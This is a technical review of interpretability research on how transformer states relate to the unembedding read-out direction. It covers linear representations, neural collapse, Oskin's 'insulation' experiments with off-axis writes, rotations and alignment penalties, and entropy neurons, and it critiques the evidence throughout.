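Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analyse what happens when rows and states train together on concepts that determine the next token. Their analysis centres on the loss exp(−u·v), where u is the difference between two tokens' rows and v is the difference between two states. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of v to u and a multiple of u to v. If u and v start at right angles, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), one step of size 0.1 gives (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart, and further steps keep reducing the angle.

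This loss comes from a simplified model of text in which every concept has two values. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, which depends on whether the next token is "king" or "queen". If the context has already established that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have zero probability. The softmax can approach zero only if the gaps between some logits keep growing, and separating those logits increasingly determines the direction in which the rows grow.

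Jiang and colleagues prove that if the states are fixed, the row differences become parallel for all pairs of tokens that differ only in this concept. If the rows and states are trained together, and start out mutually orthogonal and equal in length, the row differences also become parallel to the difference between the states. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between row differences and state differences was 0.97 to 0.99.

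In LLaMA-2 7B, they compared the average difference between the states for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences with row differences for 27 concepts. Matching concepts aligned better than unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. They suggest that natural language is more complex than their model and that some concepts need more than one dimension. The theorems also cover only part of the real training loss and assume that each token corresponds to one combination of concept values. The number of cats in a passage doesn't affect most of the tokens that follow, so counts usually don't meet the condition for alignment.

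The same theory describes when the training text requires a right angle. The log odds between two tokens are the state's dot product with the difference between the tokens' rows. If learning a concept's value should leave those odds unchanged, the resulting change in the state must be orthogonal to that difference. For example, in texts where the number of cats has nothing to do with whether the next digit is 3 or 4, accurate predictions require the count direction to be orthogonal to the difference between the rows for "3" and "4". This requirement is a restoring force of the kind that H describes, but it does not force the count direction to be orthogonal to each row separately.

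### When the concept is the label

In an image classifier, the concept is the class label, so it is relevant to every training example and ε is 1. Late in training, these networks undergo *neural collapse*, in which the final states for each class converge on the class mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart, and each class's output row lines up with its mean.

The force formula shows why the rows line up. Suppose there are C equally common classes with evenly spaced means that add up to zero, and the model gives the correct class a probability of p and divides the rest equally among the others. The force on the row for class t is then

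(1 − p)/(C − 1) · μₜ,

where μₜ is the class mean. Every step adds more of the mean to the row, while weight decay removes whatever else the row contained at the start.

Neural collapse usually requires balanced classes, at most one more class than there are dimensions, unambiguous labels, and continued training after the error reaches zero. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that language models meet none of these conditions. The children's stories they used for training contain 29,233 distinct tokens, far more than the 64 to 1,024 dimensions of their models, and some tokens are much more common than others. More than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continue with a comma, so identical contexts have different correct next tokens.

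Among trained models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, the larger ones had states that clustered more tightly around the mean for each next token, but their rows did not line up more closely with those means. Alignment did become more even across tokens as width increased. It may still matter for performance. Across 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training data, alignment accounted for 32% of the variation in loss on new text.

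The mean state for a next token is also the target for a digit's row in Garcia's argument. In Wu and Papyan's models, the rows did not reliably align even with these mean states, although training optimises next-token prediction. It would therefore be surprising if the rows aligned with a count, which is usually irrelevant to the next token. However, the models are small and were trained on simple text.

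*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the theory of neural collapse to language. It treats the read-out's rows and the final states as free variables and derives both from a matrix that records which tokens follow which contexts. The main patterns in that matrix correspond to concepts. A count that does not affect which tokens can follow would leave no pattern in the matrix, so the theory gives no reason to expect the count's direction to align with the read-out's rows.

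### A mismatch that training removes

*Learning to Read Out* tracks grammatical number, which does affect the next token in many sentences. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is" because the subject is plural. By step 512 of training, a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly from the final state of Pythia-6.9B, but the model's choice between the verbs was still at chance. No layers remain between that state and the logits, so the number must have been stored in directions nearly perpendicular to the difference between the two verbs' unembedding rows.

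The output rows were lagging behind the states. Applying the unembedding from step 1,000 to states from step 256 of the smaller Pythia-1B lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of loss under the natural logarithm). Across the Pythia models, the rows reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training.

To test whether the speed at which the unembedding's rows change was responsible, the researchers trained small models of 31 million parameters with different learning rates for the unembedding. They compared a probe with the model's output on another property, how common the next token is. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but not until step 2,048 at a quarter of it. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run. The unembedding also holds about 42% of the parameters in models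 this small, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

Many sentences require a verb to agree with its subject, but few tokens depend on a count. This fits the idea that the rows turn towards a concept when it often determines the next token. But agreement and counting also differ in how much computation they need, so the comparison is only suggestive. Measuring the angle between the count direction and the digit rows at all 154 public checkpoints of each Pythia model would show whether the rows were still turning when training stopped.

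## Why keeping concepts away from the output direction can help a model

Oskin argues that a near-right angle to the output read-out helps small transformers because it stops attention from disturbing the next-token prediction when attention mixes information from different tokens. The angle alone is not enough to show this, since it can also arise by chance and persist through training without helping the model. If he is right, moving the mixed information towards the read-out should make predictions worse. He tested this by altering trained models and by training new ones under pressure to change the angle.

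Oskin's models have 125 million parameters and were trained on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. He trained nine copies of the standard version that differed only in their random seed, and five were usable. Those five had an average perplexity of 19.2 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) and scored 26.6% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The other four had perplexities between 21.6 and 39.5. That failure rate is high compared with a measurement Oskin cites, in which about one run in ten diverged early in training for a model of the same size on the same text. He deliberately left out common stabilising techniques because he treats the share of usable runs as a result in its own right.

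### What the write angle measures

The write angle is the angle between the logits that one block's write would produce alone and the model's final logits. Oskin averages it over token positions. At 0 degrees, the write raises and lowers tokens in the same proportions as the final prediction.

Attention writes lay between 75 and 96 degrees at all 12 layers, averaging about 83. Feed-forward writes stayed near 85 degrees through most of the network, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. Oskin gives no random baseline for these angles, though he does for several of his other measurements. Random writes would also average about 90 degrees.

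A write at 90 degrees doesn't necessarily lie in a subspace that the unembedding discards, although he describes it that way. Suppose the final logits for three tokens are (2, −1, −1) and a write contributes (0, 3, −3). The dot product is zero, so the write angle is 90 degrees, but the write raises the second token's odds relative to the third about 400-fold.

Few directions in the stream are nearly orthogonal to every row of the unembedding. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues computed the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). These values measure how strongly each direction moves the logits, and they drop close to zero only around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits. Oskin's models have the same width and vocabulary, and the states in their first half have a participation ratio of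 about 24. If his unembeddings are similar, a dozen directions can't hold all that variation.

The requirement is easier to meet for one prompt than for the whole vocabulary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimates that on constrained prompts, the part of the residual stream that the unembedding reads has fewer than 20 effective dimensions. Most directions could therefore have little effect on a choice between "Paris" and "Rome", even if they shift the logits of unrelated words.

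### How averaging could blur a prediction

In the text "The Louvre is in Paris. The Colosseum is in", the model should predict "Paris" at the first "in" and "Rome" at the second. Suppose that partway through the network, the state at the second "in" gives "Rome" a logit of 3 and "Paris" a logit of 1. An attention head then gives half its weight to the first "in", because the two sentences have the same structure.

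If the value vector from the first "in" carries that position's own prediction, say a logit of 6 for "Paris", half of it arrives at the second position. This raises "Paris" from 1 to 4, above "Rome" at 3. If the value vector instead carries "the name of a city comes next" along a direction orthogonal to both words' read-out rows, the two logits don't change, and a later feed-forward block can use that information.

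Oskin calls this protection "insulation". It resembles the interference condition of Garg and colleagues if we treat the unembedding rows as the probe vectors and the content from other tokens as the nuisance.

Keeping concepts away from the output direction can't be a universal rule, because a prediction sometimes requires copying a token from one position to another. Induction heads, for example, help a model continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that came next the first time. An average over 12 heads and many positions could hide a few heads that write directly towards the answer's output direction.

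### Turning the values towards the read-out

In the five usable models, Oskin tested the argument by rotating every head's value vectors slightly towards the read-out, letting attention average them as usual, and measuring the rise in next-token loss. For comparison, he applied four random rotations of the same size to each model. He then repeated the test without averaging, so each position kept its own rotated value.

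| Size of rotation | Damage relative to a random rotation | The same ratio without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 64 times (38 to 82 across models) | 1.05 times |
| 20° | 84 times (71 to 107) | 1.14 times |

This is the best evidence for insulation. The models are far more sensitive to movement towards the read-out than to other movement of the same size, and this difference disappears when the averaging is removed. But the ratios don't show how large the damage is, because dividing a small loss by a tiny one can give 64.

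The control without averaging also has a weakness, because it stops all movement of information between tokens and so badly damages the model before any rotation. If Oskin measured the damage from the intact model's loss, the harm from losing attention would far exceed the effect of either rotation and push the ratio towards 1. He explains the main ratio's drop to 16 at 40 degrees similarly, saying that a rotation that large harms the model whichever way it points. A cleaner control would average the original values as usual but apply the change caused by the rotation without averaging it.

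The test also used fully trained models, whose later layers work with values in their usual positions. It shows that these models depend on the arrangement, but training could have produced it for some other reason. Oskin acknowledges that he inferred his explanation of why attention needs such a space from this experiment.

Feed-forward writes are the hardest to explain on that account. Feed-forward blocks don't average across tokens, so they have no blur to avoid, yet over layers 1 to 7 their writes had a mean angle of 84.5 degrees, almost the same as attention's 84.9. Oskin replies that both kinds of block share one workspace. Attention requires the workspace to be off-axis, and the feed-forward blocks write there because the content they work on is already there. This is plausible, but the near-identical angles would also fit the simpler explanation that most writes early in a network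 have little to do with the final prediction.

### The answer arrives late and by addition

If concepts are stored away from the output direction, the model still has to turn them into a prediction. The last layers might rotate the accumulated content onto the read-out, or they might leave it in place and add the answer separately along the read-out.

Layers only add vectors to the state, but an addition can have the same effect as a rotation. Suppose the first axis is the read-out direction and the state is (0, 5). Adding (5, −5) gives (5, 0), which is the old state rotated by 90 degrees with its length unchanged. Adding (5, 0) instead gives (5, 5), which keeps the old content and makes the state 1.41 times as long.

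Oskin distinguished rotation from new content with an orthogonal Procrustes fit, which finds the single rotation that best carries one set of states onto another. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation explained 0.38 of the change, and 64% of the resulting state was new content orthogonal to the rotated old state. The states also became 1.74 times as long, which a rotation can't cause. To check the method, he inserted a real rotation between two layers, and the fit recovered it perfectly.

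The first half of the network gave a similar result. Between layers 1 and 6, where states move away from the read-out, the best rotation explained 0.33 and 81% of the state was new. These figures add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of the same total, although he calls the two measures complementary. He also fitted separate rotations for 44 common token types, in case a rotation fit some of them well. Even the types that fit best, mostly function words and punctuation, averaged only 0.20.

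Larger models appear to work similarly. Lombardo and colleagues found that each layer's update was roughly orthogonal to the existing state in all eight of their models, so the updates mostly add content and remove little. In the last stretch of layers, strong updates confined to few dimensions aligned the winning token with the unembedding. This stretch was about as many layers long in deep models as in shallow ones, while the middle grew with depth. They describe the effective number of dimensions as concentrating at the end, whereas the participation ratio of Oskin's states rose from about ten in the middle of the network to 70 or more at the final layer.

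Oskin also split the final answer's logit into the contributions from each write to the residual stream. The last few feed-forward blocks contributed almost all of it, with about a third coming from the final block. Attention and the token embedding contributed almost nothing directly, although attention moved much of the information those feed-forward blocks used.

Writes at 55 degrees or more from the answer's direction can add up to a state that points straight at the answer, because the parts that favour the answer all have the same sign and accumulate. The remaining parts favour various other tokens and largely cancel. After the final write, their sum was only 0.18 times as large as it would be if their directions were random. These parts do reach the logits, where those from other writes largely cancel them.

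With the logit lens, the model's final top token first ranked first and stayed there at layer 9.2 of 12 on average, and at 39% of positions this happened only at the final layer. This measures when the answer appears in the read-out, which can be much later than when the model has the information. The tuned lenses of Lombardo and colleagues recovered many final tokens much earlier than the logit lens did. The angle between the state and the final logits also has to reach zero at the last layer, because the model computes the final logits from that state.

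### Concept directions that turn together

In the five usable models, the concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next before the models output an answer. They stayed off the read-out axis throughout, so their angle to it barely changed.

Oskin estimated one rotation per layer from about 250,000 ordinary token states, without using the concepts. That rotation predicted the concept directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93. Assuming that the directions hadn't moved gave 0.76, the value expected from a 29-degree turn (cos² 29° is 0.76). The directions therefore turn nearly as a rigid body, which largely preserves the angles between them. Henry's finding that concept directions change substantially with depth in larger models could partly reflect the same motion.

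A simple model of a layer explains the turn. If the best linear approximation to the layer's write is Ah, the next state is about (I + A)h. Any invertible matrix combines a stretch with an orthogonal map, which here is a rotation. A symmetric A of moderate size only stretches the state. With

A = [[0, −0.55], [0.55, 0]],

The matrix A is antisymmetric, so swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Multiplying any vector by I + A turns it by arctan 0.55, or about 29 degrees.

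Oskin measured an antisymmetric share of 0.675 to 0.687 in the trained layers, close to the 0.706 of a random matrix. Nothing in training pushes a layer's input and output weights to combine into a symmetric matrix, so the turning need not serve a special purpose.

### Training every layer onto the read-out

If the insulation account is right, a model should perform worse when training forces its middle layers to align with the read-out. Oskin tried two ways of forcing this alignment and got different results.

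He first added a penalty for any difference between a layer's logit-lens prediction and the model's final prediction. As he strengthened the penalty, the angle between the mid-network state and the final logits fell from 75 degrees to 15, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 27.1% to 14.2%, and perplexity rose from 19 to 28. The penalty is harsh because it requires even the first layer to produce the final prediction, before the model has gathered the information it needs. The loss of quality may therefore have little to do with moving concepts closer to the output direction.

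The second penalty depended only on the angle between each layer's logit-lens output and the final logits. Of 15 runs, eight finished and six were usable. In those six, the angle fell to about 13 degrees. LAMBADA accuracy was 25.8% and perplexity was 19.5, both still within the range of the ordinary models. By these measures, a small transformer can perform normally without the off-axis arrangement.

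The drawbacks were easier to see inside the network. The participation ratio in the first half of the network fell from about 25 to 14, with individual runs between 9 and 21. The feed-forward blocks contributed +9,103 to the answer's logit and attention contributed −8,113, so the two mostly cancelled. In the ordinary models, the feed-forward total was only +255. Oskin interprets attention's negative contribution as correcting the blur that averaging on the read-out would cause. The cancellation fits that interpretation, but he did not repeat the value-rotation test on these models, which would have checked it more directly.

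It isn't clear that the lower participation ratio does any harm. Among the models in Oskin's later experiments, an average ratio of 54 gave no better quality than an average of 30. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in these models. He leaves open whether the missing dimensions would matter at a larger scale or on other tasks. This matters in practice because some researchers train middle layers to be readable through the output layer, so that a model can stop computing early and save time.

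### Asking for ninety degrees and supplying a rotation

Oskin next used the angle penalty to train for a sharper version of the natural pattern, with angles to the final logits of exactly 90 degrees in the first six layers and 0 degrees in the last six. Six of eight runs diverged. The two that finished met the targets, but one reached a perplexity of 20.6 and the other 33.0.

In the worse run, the states occupied too few directions, with a participation ratio of about 2 through the first four layers. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it constrains only the angle to the output direction, not the number of directions in use. States confined to two off-axis directions satisfy it as well as states spread over fifty.

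He then kept the penalty and added a fixed rotation halfway through the network. It turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁). In the "sparse" version, the pairs are neighbouring coordinates. The "dense" version mixes all 768 coordinates with a random rotation before the 90-degree turn and undoes the mixing after it.

| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity | Participation ratio, first half |
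|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 26.6% | 19.2 | 24 |
| All layers at 0° | 6 of 15 | 25.8% | 19.5 | 14 |
| 90° then 0°, penalty only | 2 of 8 | 16.1% and 23.7% | 33.0 and 20.6 | 4 to 22 |
| The same with a dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 25.7% | 19.3 | 54 |
| The same with a sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 26.0% | 19.2 | 30 |

The rotation clearly makes the penalty easier to train with. All 9 runs with the sparse version succeeded, compared with 2 of 8 with the penalty alone. If the sparse version made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. For the dense version, the figure is about 4%. One of the two successes with the penalty alone had a perplexity of 33.0, which would have counted as a failure among the ordinary runs.

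Oskin suggests that the model no longer has to find a stable off-axis space and stay in it at the same time. There may be a narrower reason in the arithmetic of the rotation. The dot product of (x₁, x₂) and (−x₂, x₁) is always zero, so the rotation turns every state exactly 90 degrees. Any state that lands along an unembedding row must have been at right angles to that row just before. The rotation therefore produces the change in angle that the penalty requires at the halfway point. The models don't rely on the rotation alone, however, since most of the state after the halfway point was still new content.

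There is weaker evidence that the rotation makes training more reliable than ordinary training. A split of 9 of 9 against 5 of 9 would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and the two groups differ in the penalty as well as the rotation. Runs with the rotation but no penalty would separate their effects. The baseline also fails unusually often, so standard stabilising techniques might remove the advantage.

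### Why one off-axis frame is as good as another

The sparse and dense rotations placed the concepts along very different directions, yet the models were equally good. Oskin's results suggest that the choice of coordinate directions for the off-axis content, which he calls a *frame*, is arbitrary.

Elhage and colleagues described this freedom to rotate the stream, but here it applies only to the part that the unembedding doesn't read. If the unembedding reads only the first two of four numbers, a model can store a count and a date along the other two axes, or along those axes rotated by 40 degrees, and produce the same outputs. Nothing in the training text favours one version, so the random starting weights determine which one the model learns. In a real model the freedom is only approximate, because the unembedding reads almost every direction at least a little.

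This freedom appeared in two ordinary models trained from different seeds. After Oskin rotated one to match the other's read-out as closely as possible (R² = 0.81), their concept frames were still 89.7 degrees apart on average. Unrelated frames would be about 91 degrees apart, while repeated measurements within one model differed by about 20 degrees. A probe vector from one model is therefore useless in a copy trained from a different seed unless a researcher first matches the two models' internal states. Across 25 runs with 13 different fixed rotations, LAMBADA accuracy ranged from 22.6% to 28.7%, and no rotation clearly differed from the rest.

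Oskin could also choose the frame in advance by drawing a random set of perpendicular axes and penalizing correlations between the state's coordinates along them. In seven of eight runs the model trained successfully, and the remaining correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker along the chosen axes than along others. Perplexity rose by only 0.4. He hopes researchers could use this to make models easier to interpret, but uncorrelated coordinates don't guarantee that, since a concept can still be spread over many of them.

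### The offset as a misalignment

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, regard the distance between middle layers and the output as a flaw to reduce. The residual stream starts as the current token's embedding, and each layer adds to it. They are concerned that the embedding stays in this sum and may interfere with predicting the next token.

One experiment used the logit lens on Gemma-2-2B to measure how often each layer's top five tokens included the current token or the next one, across 1,000 text sequences. Early layers matched the current token and late layers matched the next one, with the change at around layer 17 of 26. In a sample text, many of the layers in between decoded to nothing meaningful. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar transition at different depths.

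To weaken the old content, Lys and colleagues multiplied the stream by a factor α below 1 before adding a layer's write:

h(ℓ+1) = αh(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)).

They trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, either weakening the stream at one fixed layer or learning where to weaken it. The learned version improved scores on four benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.8 points. On LAMBADA, its score rose from 33.0 to 33.5. Oskin's usable baselines, which are similar in size, differed by 1.7 points on LAMBADA when only the random seed changed, so gains this small need to hold across several seeds to be convincing.

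The explanation also doesn't fit well with where the improvements occurred. Weakening the stream at the first layer helped most consistently, even though the transition to the next token happens deep in the network. The factor α also shrinks everything in the stream equally, so it can't single out the current token.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Lys and colleagues want less of the current token in the residual stream, which doesn't require the middle layers to point toward the answer. Oskin describes his on-axis training as their remedy taken to its limit, but it trains for something different, because a state can contain nothing of the current token and still be 90 degrees from the final logits.

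His fixed rotation may even do part of what they want. His models use the same matrix for the input embedding and the unembedding, so each token's embedding initially points along that token's own output row. A 90-degree rotation makes it perpendicular to that row. This could be one reason the rotation helps. Running the experiment on models with separate input and output matrices, like those in Garcia's study, would test this explanation.

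### Entropy neurons

The clearest example of a model benefiting from writing away from the output direction involves its confidence. Stolfo and colleagues studied *entropy neurons*, units in the last feed-forward block with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions that the unembedding maps nearly to zero.

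Neurons that write at right angles to the useful part of a state can still affect the output through the final normalisation. Suppose the useful part has length 3 and a neuron adds 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5. Normalisation divides the state by its total length, so the useful part shrinks from 1 to 0.6. If the top token led its only rival by 5 logits, it now leads by 3, and its probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%.

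To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss, once normally and once with the normalisation's scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, in models up to the size of LLaMA2 7B.

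*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) adds evidence from GPT-2 models retrained to work without this normalisation. The models became overconfident, and removing their entropy neurons no longer had an effect. Ordinary retraining also weakened the neurons somewhat, so removing the normalisation may not account for the whole change. These neurons may also influence more than confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), disabling them changed whether models answered from the prompt or from stored knowledge more often than disabling random neurons did. But they don't explain every difference in confidence, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, although confidence had changed.

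Entropy neurons show that training can preserve directions with almost no direct effect on the logits because those directions are useful. They support insulation only indirectly, since they occupy very few dimensions and their function is unrelated to averaging across tokens.

Neuroscientists have proposed a similar arrangement in the brain. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that were preparing to reach but holding still. The neurons changed their activity well before the movement, but the muscles did not respond because the changes cancelled out in the combined signal. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons, one can rise by 5 while the other falls by 5 with no effect. Kaufman and colleagues call such patterns "output-null" and those that drive the muscles "output-potent". Lebedev (2017),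 in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, objects that the model appears to contradict some earlier results. The comparison with transformers is loose, because muscles respond to the cortex continuously, whereas the unembedding reads only the final state. A transformer could therefore hold content along the read-out direction in its middle layers and cancel it before the end, much as Oskin's on-axis models do.
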